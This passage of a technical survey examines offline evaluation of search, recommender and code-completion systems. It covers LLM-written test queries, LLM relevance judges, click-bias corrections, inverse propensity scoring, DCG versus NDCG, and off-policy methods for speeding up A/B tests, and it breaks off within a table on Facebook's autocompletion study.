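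A test collection written by a language model might favour rankers that use the same model. Rahmani and colleagues (2024) grouped systems by whether they used GPT models, T5, both or neither, and saw little or no such bias. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same TREC data and saw more sign of bias. In their plots, GPT-based systems consistently did better on GPT-4's queries or labels than on the human ones.

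They also fitted a regression to the scores. Using GPT-4 as the judge raised NDCG by 0.21. GPT-based systems gained a further 0.03 in mean average precision, but had no statistically significant extra gain in NDCG. The regression has no term for GPT-based systems answering GPT-4's queries, so it tests for bias in the labels but not in the queries. Any bias towards GPT-based systems seems too small to change most comparisons, since *STCALIR* (2026), a paper on Algerian legal search, gives the range of τ in the 2025 analysis as 0.72 to 0.91. Any such bias could still decide a close comparison between a GPT-based ranker and a rival.

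Chroma, which makes a search database, published a similar comparison, *Generative Benchmarking*, in April 2025. It used questions from a support bot run by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers. The bot answers questions about the company's documentation. Hong, Troynikov and colleagues took 2,003 distinct questions from the bot's users, went through 693 of them by hand, and found a matching document for 560. For the artificial set, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out 8,490 documents that users might ask about and wrote one query for each. The instructions given to the model described the product and included some real questions to imitate.

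The test covered four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find the documents closest to a query.

| Model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
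| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

The models rank in the same order on both sets by Recall@10, but the bottom two swap places by NDCG@10. Their scores are close on the generated queries, which is why Hong and colleagues play down the swap. On the real queries, however, the Jina model led by 0.059, the widest gap between adjacent models in the ranking. A team choosing between the two using only the generated queries would have seen no reason to prefer the Jina model.

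MTEB, a popular public benchmark, ranks the Jina model above text-embedding-3-large, but text-embedding-3-large did better on both real users' questions and the generated queries. This suggests that queries written from a company's own documents are a better guide than a general benchmark. However, the evidence comes from one product and four models. None of the models is built on Claude, so the experiment can't show whether generated queries favour rankers from the same family as the model that wrote them.

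This method has two other problems. Every generated query has an answer in the documents, but 133 of the 693 real questions (19%) had none, and Hong and colleagues left those out of the scores. Generated queries may also repeat existing ones. When the researchers asked Claude to write queries about passages in a public English Wikipedia benchmark, about 12% were identical or nearly identical to the benchmark's own, presumably because Claude had seen them in training.

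### The case for language models as judges

The person who labels a search result is usually not the person who searched, and may misunderstand what the searcher wanted. For example, if someone types a company's name to reach its website, an assessor who doesn't realize this will not give credit to a ranker that puts the site first. More labels from the same assessors would repeat the mistake. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft addressed this problem in its search engine, Bing.

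Bing collected judgments from searchers at or near the time of the search. The searchers were employees, contractors and members of the public, and their judgments gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. The team measured how well different labellers predicted those preferences. The table compares these labellers with typical crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

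| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | baseline |
| GPT-4 | +28% | one twentieth |

Bing has used language models for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. When the team retrained parts of the ranker on labels from these models, the ranker improved as much as it normally does in about six months. Outsiders can't check these results because the searchers' judgments are private. The researchers therefore repeated part of the work on a public TREC collection from 2004.

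Thomas and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-4's labels and human labels on 3,000 documents with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 32 versions of the instructions to GPT-4, κ ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Paraphrasing the best version in 42 ways gave values from 0.50 to 0.72. For comparison, they calculate a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier study. A language model can therefore match people, but a careless prompt can make it much worse, and only a set of trusted human labels will show whether it has. Bing still has trained assessors relabel a sample every week.

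*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) reproduced Bing's labeller as a free tool, using the public version of GPT-4o. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of TREC's trial of the tool that year. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of results for 301 queries from recent Bing logs. NIST's assessors labelled 27 of the queries entirely by hand, and UMBRELA labelled all 301.

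On the 27 shared queries, the two sets of labels ranked the systems with a τ of 0.89 on NDCG@20 and 0.94 on NDCG@100. When the systems were ranked on a single query, τ on NDCG@20 averaged only 0.55. Averaging over many queries largely cancels out the labeller's errors on individual ones, so a small benchmark is riskier. With nine queries, τ fell to about 0.77. The researchers also had assessors check or correct UMBRELA's labels, but this did not visibly improve the ranking. They conclude that automatic labels can replace manual ones for ranking systems in TREC-style evaluations.

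UMBRELA graded more generously than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that assessors put one grade lower, compared with 263 on which both gave the top grade. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, one passage described him accurately through clues without naming him. UMBRELA connected the clues to Marius and gave the passage the top grade, while the assessor marked it irrelevant. It isn't obvious which grade the searcher would have agreed with.

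Later results look similar. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports that, when grades are reduced to relevant or not relevant, UMBRELA's κ with TREC assessors is 0.42 to 0.50 over five years of collections. *TRUE* (2025) reports 0.20 to 0.45 for another labelling method. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) replaced the single model with a group that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They again found strong agreement on the ranking of whole systems and weaker agreement on single queries.

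The published TREC 2025 scores for NDCG@30 had the same ten leading entries, out of 46, under manual and automatic labels, and the same top two. But 11 of the 45 pairs within those ten were in the opposite order, which gives a τ of 0.51. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since the assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 queries.

### The case against them

A high τ over all systems is easy to achieve, because most benchmarks include some weak systems that any sensible labels will put at the bottom. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example. The researchers kept a first batch of human labels and marked all remaining documents irrelevant without looking at them. The resulting ranking of systems still had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from full human labels.

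Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC 2024 scores. Among the top 20 systems, Kendall's τ between the rankings from manual and UMBRELA labels was 0.51, so the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of system pairs differently. The system ranked first with UMBRELA labels came fifth with manual labels. Researchers who claim to have beaten the best existing system need comparisons among the top systems to be right.

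Their other objection had already appeared in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), in which Faggioli and colleagues obtained a τ of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 but still advised against dropping human labels, partly because language models would end up grading other language models. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who also worked on the TREC 2024 study, makes the argument more sharply in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). He argues that a program that decides whether a document is relevant is itself a search system. If its labels define the right answer, a ranker that uses the same program gets a perfect score, and the evaluation cannot identify a better ranker.

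Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo demonstrated the problem at TREC 2024. It pooled the results of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade the documents much as an automatic judge would, and submitted them in order of grade. This entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the manual labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists with the same grades.

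| Systems compared | τ, as submitted | τ, after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 NDCG on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the manual ones. The striking result in the last row is based on only ten pairs, seven of which were in the opposite order. The simulation is also a worst case, since competitors would not normally have the exact labels used to score them.

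The reordering also improved the systems' scores on human labels. UMBRELA's grades are good at finding relevant documents, so developers will want to build them into their rankers, whether or not they mean to cheat. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-fitting to the language model, but report that at Bing the model's labels were closer to searchers' preferences than human labellers' were.

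The two sides partly disagree about what the labels should match. Clarke and Dietz treat NIST's assessors as the standard. In the 2024 round, however, the queries came from Bing's logs, so the assessors, like UMBRELA, had to infer a stranger's intention. Upadhyay and colleagues also lacked the money and time to have two people label the same queries, so nobody knows how well two assessors would have agreed on the top 20 systems. Whichever standard is right, the objection about rankers that contain the judge applies to any fixed automatic judge, however accurate, and human labels are the obvious protection against it. Bing keeps that protection by using searchers' own judgments to decide whether the model's labels are good enough, but a public benchmark with no human labels lacks it.

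### Simulated clicks

Search companies also have clicks, which cost nothing and come from the searchers themselves. But people click more on results near the top, partly because they never look at the rest. Several methods are designed to correct for this when a ranker is trained on clicks. The best known divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position.

Testing such a method requires both clicks and a trusted measure of relevance, and academic researchers seldom have both. The usual solution is to take a dataset in which experts have graded the results for each query, and to generate the clicks. A simple ranker orders the documents, and the simulator turns each expert grade into a probability that a user would find the document relevant. It then produces clicks with the formula

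P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(document is relevant)

In this invented example, users always look at the first result but look at the third only a third of the time.

| Document | Position | Chance of a look | Chance of relevance | Click rate | Click rate ÷ chance of a look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A ranker that learns from the raw clicks will put A first. After the correction, B ranks above A, in agreement with the experts' grades.

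The correction works here because the division exactly undoes the multiplication that produced the clicks. The evaluator then scores the ranker against expert grades, the same kind that generated the clicks. So the experiment is a good check on the mathematics, but it assumes that position affects real users in this way and that they click on the documents experts would approve of.

### Baidu's real clicks

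In 2022, Zou and colleagues released data from the Chinese search engine Baidu that let researchers test both assumptions. The data covered 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks and included expert grades for about 7,000 queries. The team found that four correction methods did no better overall than learning from raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reason to doubt this result, because a random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than every model in the original comparison. When they rebuilt the experiment, they removed placeholder results (over 20% of the data), trained new language models from scratch and tuned every method. They also estimated the effect of position on clicks in four ways, and all four showed a strong effect, so there was a bias to correct.

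The table gives their results on the expert grades, using features from one of their own language models. Scores are in DCG@10, which is NDCG without the final scaling, so they can be far above 1. The three training methods have the ranker learn from each result separately, from whole lists, or from pairs of results.

| Training on clicks | No correction | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.66 |
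| Whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Pairs of results (LambdaRank) | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The choice of training method mattered much more than the correction. Random ordering scored 6.69. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that does not use clicks, scored 9.54, higher than every ranker trained on clicks. When Hager and colleagues gave a ranker BM25's scores as one of its inputs and trained it on clicks, it did worse than BM25 alone.

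The corrections consistently improved only the prediction of clicks in the log. On a set of traditional text features, the best correction cut the prediction error from 0.247 to 0.228, while its score on the expert grades fell slightly. Better click prediction is weak evidence of a better ranker, because a model can improve its predictions just by learning that people rarely click on the eighth result, which doesn't help it rank the documents.

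### Experts or clicks as the truth

The Baidu result may mean that learning from clicks failed, or that the expert grades were the wrong test. Hager and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because an expert sees only a query and a document, while a user's results may be personalised and the search may be one of several in the same task. They suggest testing click-based methods on what they are designed to do, such as estimating the effect of position or attracting more clicks.

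Clicks are also imperfect evidence of relevance, because people click before they have read the document and can click only on what the ranker in use at the time showed them. Clarke and Dietz would object that relevance depends on whether a document is useful for someone's task, which a click alone doesn't establish.

Much of the gap may have a less fundamental explanation. The clicks came from the top ten results, but the experts graded documents from as far down as the top 1,000. Rankers that had seen only plausible results during training then had to filter out many irrelevant ones, a task that suits a word-matching formula. Only about 13% of the graded queries also appeared in the click data that Hager and colleagues analysed, which left little chance to compare users and experts on the same searches.

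Searchers' own judgments, like those collected at Bing, or a live test of the rankers on Baidu's users would provide better evidence, but the Baidu study had neither. The released data records how long users stayed on a page and whether they went back to the results, which might help separate useful clicks from disappointing ones. Hager and colleagues used only clicks and positions, so this has yet to be tested.

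## Why logged clicks can favour the wrong ranker

All click logs, including Baidu's, record choices only among the items the system in use showed. A log therefore holds plenty of evidence about items the system showed often and little or none about the rest. This difference in exposure (whether and how often the system showed an item) can give the worse of two recommenders the higher offline score.

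Suppose a website recommends one of two items on each visit, and its log covers 1,000 visits.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on which the site showed it | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 20 |
| Share of all clicks | 82% | 18% |
| Clicks per showing | 10% | 20% |

In a replay, a recommender that always picks A matches 90 of the 110 recorded clicks, and one that always picks B matches 20. But visitors clicked B twice as often as A when each was shown. Over the next 1,000 visits, the site could expect about 100 clicks from always showing A and 200 from always showing B.

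*Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) adds that tests on such data are worst at detecting performance changes on items that got too little exposure. A new ranker that promotes neglected items will therefore be the hardest to evaluate. The problem is probably milder in code completion, where programmers will type the name they want if it isn't in the list. People browsing recommendations often have no particular item in mind, so their clicks depend heavily on what they are shown.

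### Weighting each click by the chance of exposure

An off-policy estimate uses logs made under an old system to estimate how a new one would have done. The simplest kind works like the correction for position in search clicks, but uses the chance that the system showed the item at all. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, give the standard formula, called inverse propensity scoring. For clicks, it is

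estimated clicks per visit = (1/n) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × click

The sum runs over all n logged visits. For each visit, p_old is the chance that the old system would show the visitor the item they saw, and p_new is the chance that the new system would. The last term is 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 if not.

In the example, the old system showed A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Clicks on an item that the new recommender never shows get a weight of zero.

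| New recommender | Clicks that count | Weight of each | Estimated clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90 | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 90 × 1.11 / 1,000 = 0.10 |
| Always B | 20 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 20 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.20 |

The estimates now match the click rates, and B comes out ahead. But the weighting makes B's estimate noisier, because each click on B counts as ten. Five extra clicks on B, which could easily happen by luck, would raise its estimate from 0.20 to 0.25, while five extra clicks on A would raise A's from 0.100 to only 0.106. The standard error of B's estimate (its typical error from chance) is about 0.044. A live test that showed B on 1,000 visits would have a standard error of about 0.013, so the evaluator would need roughly twelve times as many logged visits to match that precision.

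This problem gets worse when the old system shows an item less often. If it had shown B on only ten visits, each click on B would count as a hundred. There would also be about a one in nine chance that nobody clicked, in which case the estimate for B, the better item, would be zero.

Evaluators have several ways to reduce the noise, and each has a drawback. The easiest is to cap the weights. A cap of 5 halves B's standard error, but it also halves B's estimate, to 0.10, which eliminates its lead over A. Evaluators can also train a model to predict clicks and average its predictions for the items the new system would show. These estimates are steadier, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong.

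The "doubly robust" method combines a model's predictions with the weights. Suppose a model predicts that 15% of visitors will click B. That implies 15 clicks from the 100 showings, but the log has 20. Multiplying the five extra clicks by their weight of 10 and dividing by the 1,000 visits gives 0.05, which raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.20. The standard error falls only slightly, to 0.040, because the model gives every visitor the same prediction. A model that predicted which visitors were likely to click would reduce it more.

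### Conditions for using the weights

Inverse propensity scoring is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if every item the new system might show a visitor also had some chance of appearing under the old one. Konishi and colleagues call this the common support assumption. If the old system never showed B, the log has no clicks on B, so the formula gives an estimate of zero however good B is.

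The evaluator must also know each visitor's chances of being shown A or B. The example assumes that the site chose between them at random. If it had shown B only to people who had bought something similar, B's 20% click rate would describe those people, and other visitors might click on it much less often.

Many systems do not choose at random. A ranker that always shows a given visitor the same item has zero probability of showing that visitor anything else, so the log lacks the data to evaluate a different choice. Even where there is some randomness, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of a result being displayed was complicated to obtain at Airbnb because the search system has so many parts.

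A company can create suitable data by deliberately adding randomness. *ACT* (2025) describes a recommender that, on a small share of requests, picks two candidate items at random and shows them in prominent positions. The evaluator can then check which of the two each proposed ranking formula would have put first. Shuffling the whole list would give information about more combinations, but it could make the recommendations much worse for users.

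### Ranked lists and DCG

For a ranked list, the chance of the exact list is no use as a weight. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 items from 100, even before putting them in order, so almost no list appears in a log twice. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, avoid this by weighting each item separately, using the chance that the user sees it. They show that a version of DCG (NDCG without the final scaling) is then an unbiased estimate of the reward in live use, such as clicks or likes. This requires five assumptions:

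1. What a user does in one session does not depend on the rankings shown in other sessions.
2. The chance that a user sees an item depends only on its position.
3. The reward from an item does not depend on the other items in the list.
4. The chance of a reward is the item's quality for that user multiplied by the chance that the user sees it.
5. Any item that users might see under the new ranker also had some chance of being seen under the old one.

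Each logged reward then counts as

reward × P(user sees the new position) / P(user sees the old position)

In the earlier click example, the chance that someone views an item is 1 in the first position and 1/3 in the third. A click on an item that the new ranker moves from third to first therefore counts as three clicks, and a click on an item it moves from first to third counts as a third of one. The old ranker doesn't have to randomize here, because the weights come from how far people read. But it must have placed the item where some people would see it, so the method can't evaluate items that never reached the list.

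Ordinary DCG applies a logarithmic discount for an item's new position but doesn't correct for its old one, so an item that the old ranker put at the top keeps the advantage of the extra clicks it collected there. The logarithm is also only a guess at how attention falls with position. Jeunen and colleagues think neither simplification is likely to hold in practice, and ordinary DCG is therefore biased even if all five assumptions are true.

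### How normalising can change the order

Most research reports NDCG, which divides each session's DCG by the best possible score for that session. This can't change which ranker is ahead within one session, but Jeunen and colleagues prove with a small example that it can when the evaluator averages over several sessions. In the example, one ranker always shows item 1 and the other always shows item 2. The first user gets a reward of 1 from item 1 and nothing from item 2. The second user gets 1 from item 1 and 2.5 from item 2.

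| | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCG, always item 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| DCG, always item 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| NDCG, always item 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| NDCG, always item 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The scores in the table are divided by the quality of the best single item, whereas Jeunen and colleagues divide by the combined quality of both items. Their method gives averages of 0.64 and 0.36 and the same reversal. Showing item 2 earns more in total, but NDCG gives no extra weight to the second user's larger reward.

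To see how often this happens, they trained 192 versions of two kinds of recommender on half of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of film ratings, and tested them on the other half. DCG and NDCG ranked about 25% of the pairs of versions in opposite orders. The choice of metric therefore matters, but this test can't show which metric real viewers would agree with, because MovieLens doesn't record which films people were shown in lists.

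The problem disappears when every session has the same best possible score, as in a code-completion replay with one correct name per request, where DCG and NDCG are identical. One argument for NDCG is that a few very active users should not decide the result. Jeunen and colleagues reply that a company with this concern should first choose a live metric that reflects it, then derive an offline estimate of that metric. They also point out that the best possible list can't be worked out from a log, since users reacted only to what they saw.

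### Offline DCG against live rewards

Jeunen and colleagues then used a live test with over 40 million users on a short-video platform, where tapping a video in the main feed opens a second feed of similar ones. For each day of about a week, they calculated the average reward per session and the offline scores from that day's log. They then measured the correlation between the two, where 1 means that they rose and fell together perfectly and −1 means that they moved in exactly opposite directions. The corrected scores use viewing chances estimated from the platform's own data.

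| Feed and reward | Ranker | Ordinary DCG | Corrected DCG | Corrected NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main feed, explicit (such as likes) | Old | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| | New | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Main feed, implicit (such as watching to the end) | Old | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.80 |
| | New | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| Second feed, explicit | Old | 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.42 |
| | New | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| Second feed, implicit | Old | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
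| | New | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.77 |

The corrected DCG had the highest or joint-highest correlation in every row. The correction made little difference to likes in the main feed but a large difference to viewing in the second feed. The estimates were poor for viewing in the main feed, perhaps because people leave that feed when they tap a video, so the reward from one item depends on the others.

NDCG went down on days when users were more active. Jeunen and colleagues explain this by comparing two sessions, one with a single like among two videos and one with ten likes among a thousand. The second session has more reward and a higher DCG, but an imperfect ranker is likely to be further from the ideal order there, so NDCG is lower.

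These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on at most seven days and many are not statistically significant. More importantly, they compare different days under the same ranker, but a developer needs to know which of two rankers is better.

A second analysis did compare the new system with the old one. It used 20 cases, covering five days and four kinds of reward, in which the live test had found a clear improvement. Every version of DCG and NDCG also showed an improvement in all 20. DCG detected the improvements with more statistical confidence than NDCG over a wide range of caps on the weights, but not when there was no cap.

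The perfect agreement is limited evidence, because all 20 cases come from one change to one platform, and all were improvements. A metric that always favoured the new system would also have scored 20 out of 20. Still, the result shows that NDCG can rank the better system higher even when it moves in the wrong direction from day to day.

### Recommenders in simulated worlds

Better weights can't make up for everything missing from a log. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that even complete and unbiased data may not capture long-term satisfaction, interface effects, or feedback loops, in which recommendations change what people do next and so change the data for later recommendations.

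Researchers can study feedback loops in a simulation, where they know every user's true preferences. Krauth, Dean and colleagues ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020). Most of the environments had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In the simplest, each user has a fixed liking for each topic and rates items accordingly, with random noise. In another, users come to like a topic more as they see more of it, but get bored if they see it too often in a short time. A third takes its users and items from a model fitted to real film ratings.

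In the larger environments, the researchers first gave each recommender 100,000 ratings and measured its offline performance using NDCG and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures how far predicted ratings are from actual ones. Each recommender then chose items for simulated users, collected their ratings and retrained on them, until it had 200,000 ratings in all. The researchers measured success by the average rating of the recommended items.

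Recommenders with better NDCG or RMSE generally earned higher ratings in all six environments. But among the best recommenders, further improvements in NDCG raised ratings very little. The gains in NDCG and in ratings therefore differed in size, as in case 2 of the table of invented scores in the first section.

There were also clear exceptions, mostly in the environment with changing tastes.

| Recommender | Offline | In simulated use | Explanation |
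|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular items for everyone | NDCG about the same as random choice | Much better than random choice | Users came to like the topics it kept recommending |
| AutoRec, a neural network | Poor scores | Bad at first, then level with the best | It learned from ratings of its own recommendations |
| LLORMA, which combines several simple models | Fairly low NDCG | Good from the start | It had 80,000 ratings in the offline test and 100,000 in use |
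| CF-NADE, a neural network | NDCG similar to LLORMA's | Improved much more slowly than LLORMA | Changing tastes worked against it |

When Krauth and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed, recommending the most popular items did no better than random choice, and CF-NADE did much better. The change in tastes was therefore the cause in both cases.

Which recommender did best could also depend on the amount of data. Bayes MF was among the best with 100,000 ratings, but when the experiment started with only 1,000, it finished behind SGD MF, a similar recommender. Adding some random choices made both better at predicting ratings across the whole catalogue, but it raised the ratings of the recommended items only for Bayes MF. The experiments with little data ran only once per setting, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

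The general agreement between offline scores and simulated use needs two qualifications. First, the eleven recommenders include one that chooses at random and an "oracle" that knows the true ratings. Almost any sensible metric would rank these last and first, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Second, and more importantly, the researchers drew the initial ratings at random from all pairs of users and items to isolate the effects of feedback loops, so the offline data had no exposure bias. Their result shows that offline scores can work on data without this bias, but logs from real recommenders contain it.

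### What simulated users can show

Simulation is good at finding causes. Krauth and colleagues switched off their simulated users' changing tastes and left everything else the same, which no company could do with real users. Simulation can also show that a problem is possible, such as a metric failing to capture the gains from a recommender that shapes people's tastes. It can't show how common or how large the problem is among real users, because researchers write the rules that simulated users follow.

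Krauth and colleagues accept that a recommender that succeeds in a simulation may not work on real people, but they regard failure in a simulation as strong evidence that it won't. Their own results give some reason to doubt the second claim. CF-NADE did badly under one set of simulation rules and well under another, so a recommender can fail because of a rule that real users may not follow.

Some researchers now replace the written rules with language models that act as users. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) argues that earlier agents failed to imitate how people perceive and use a platform, partly because they could not see it. The agent it proposes looks at images, moves between several pages, keeps a record of its actions and simulates fatigue. This may make its behaviour more realistic, but the clicks still come from a model. Only a comparison with real users can show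 whether those clicks favour the same recommender as theirs.

Real data in which nearly every user has seen nearly every item avoids some of these problems. KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, records how much of each video people watched for almost every pairing of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Konishi and colleagues use KuaiRec because they can calculate exactly how well any recommender would do on these users and videos. The dataset still lacks feedback loops, since the recorded viewing does not change with what a new recommender shows.

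### Using off-policy estimates to shorten live tests

Off-policy estimates are risky as a replacement for live tests, but several recent papers use them within a live test so that the test needs fewer users. If both versions in an A/B test would have shown a visitor the same item, that visitor's response adds noise but gives no information about which version is better.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the whole test as a single log, made by a system that uses each version part of the time. Each outcome then gets the weight

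(p_new − p_old) / (average chance across the test)

Suppose the old version of the website from the first example shows A on 90% of visits and B on 10%, and the new version shows A on 80% and B on 20%. Each version gets half of the visitors.

| Item | Old version | New version | Across the test | Weight of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | −0.1 / 0.85 ≈ −0.12 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.1 / 0.15 ≈ +0.67 |

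In 10,000 visits, the site would expect 850 clicks on A and 300 on B. The weighted sum is −100 + 200 = 100, or 0.01 extra clicks per visit, which is the true difference between the versions (0.12 against 0.11). An ordinary comparison of the two groups would also be right on average, but would need about 28 times as many visits to be as precise. The weights are small because the versions mostly do the same thing. The requirement that every item had some chance of exposure is also met, because any item that either version shows can appear in the test.

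Konishi and colleagues reached the same formula by a different route, for a test that splits users evenly. They first showed that, in 10,000 simulated tests of two similar recommenders, the ordinary A/B comparison picked the worse one 27% of the time, while inverse propensity scoring on the log of just one of them did so 9% of the time. Chance affects the two groups in an A/B test separately, so it can push their averages in opposite directions. When both estimates come from the same log, chance tends to push them the same way, and its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out.

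In simulated tests on the KuaiRec data, their method needed 100 to 200 samples to bring the error rate down to 5%, while the ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400. The viewing data was real, but the recommenders were artificial, and the researchers knew the exact probability of every choice.

The saving depends on how similar the two versions are. In *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025) simulated a choice among ten items, with users split evenly between two systems. Their method's variance (the square of the standard error) was about 19 times lower than the ordinary method's when the systems were similar, 2.8 times lower when they were moderately different and only 1.1 times lower when they were very different. Companies will therefore gain most when they test small changes, which also need the longest ordinary tests.

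The gain also shrinks when the outcome follows a long series of recommendations, such as a purchase after many visits. Two systems that make the same choice 95% of the time would make the same series of 32 choices only about 19% of the time. When Sakhi and colleagues had to estimate the chances of each choice from data, small errors built up over the series, and their most precise method became worse than the ordinary comparison. A more cautious version, which relies less on the weights where they are likely to be wrong, remained better than the ordinary comparison at every length tested, up to 32 steps.

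Jeunen also adapts the method to ranked lists by using the chance that a user sees each item, as in the corrected DCG. In a simulation with 100 items and 25 positions, the simplest version was much more precise than an ordinary test when the rankers were similar, but less precise when they were very different. Subtracting a typical reward for each position before applying the weights made the method more precise than the ordinary test throughout. Jeunen warns that these results all come from simulations and show which method is more precise, but not how much time a real company would save.

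Airbnb has tried a less formal version of the idea on real guests. For each search, both rankers produce a list, but the guest sees only one. If the two rankers placed the booked listing within two positions of each other, the booking counts for little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 such tests with later A/B tests of the same changes. The estimated effects had a correlation of 0.65, and the combined metric needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. The method worked badly mainly when one ranker made much better use of live information about the guest, because it could then benefit from clicks on the other ranker's list.

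## Live tests of code completion

A live test records users' actual reactions to a new model, which off-policy estimates try to predict. Several companies have published live results for code-completion models that they had also scored offline, so the live results can be compared with the offline scores.

### IntelliCode before and after release

A new model for IntelliCode, the feature that orders completions in Microsoft's Visual Studio editors, had a Recall@5 of 90% in its offline test but only 70% after release, according to *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The figures come from *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model.

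Svyatkovskiy's team tested a model that suggests which method or field should follow a dot, as in `array1.dot`. They found 7.4 million such places in 2,700 popular Python projects and kept a fifth of the files for testing. At each place, the model read the previous 80 tokens and ranked the candidates from a static analyser. The right name was among its first five suggestions in 90.23% of test cases, but in about 70% of cases after release, when there were more than 100,000 completions every working day.

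A loss of 20 points roughly equals the model's offline lead over a simple rule, which always suggests the most frequently used name and scored 72.04%. The rule would probably also have lost accuracy in real use, so the model may still have been well ahead of it.

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues suggest that users' code differs from popular open-source code, and that half-written code differs from finished code. Privacy rules prevented them from seeing the code users were writing, so they could not measure how much either difference mattered.

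They were still optimistic about offline tests because they believed models with better offline scores also do better in use. The only live evidence of their own was one comparison, in which the new model was about 50% more accurate than the one it replaced. Otherwise they relied on a Facebook study that supports a narrower claim than the one they drew from it.

### An offline test that favoured the weaker model

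In the Facebook study, Aye, Kim and Li (2020), in *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets*, trained identical models on different data and then compared them offline and live. All the code was in Hack, the company's dialect of PHP. There were three main sets of training data:

- committed code, meaning 977,000 finished files from the company's repository
- logged completions, meaning 3.4 million suggestions that programmers had accepted, with the code around them
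- snapshots, meaning 1.6 million copies of files that programmers had saved while working on them.

On each set, the researchers trained an n-gram model and a Transformer. They ran two offline tests. One was the usual artificial test, which hides randomly chosen identifiers in committed code. The other replayed logged completions.

They then ran one A/B test for the n-gram models and another for the Transformers, with about 1,800 to 2,100 programmers in each group. The editor put at most three suggestions at the top of its menu, each with a probability above 10% according to the model, and listed the rest alphabetically. They measured how many suggestions each programmer accepted per day.

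| Model and training data | Correct first guess, committed code | Correct first guess, logged completions | Accepted per day, live | Live change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, committed code | 46.2% | 20.3% | 18.1 | baseline |
| Transformer, logged completions | 31.9% | 33.1% | 19.2 | +6.2% (p = 0.040) |
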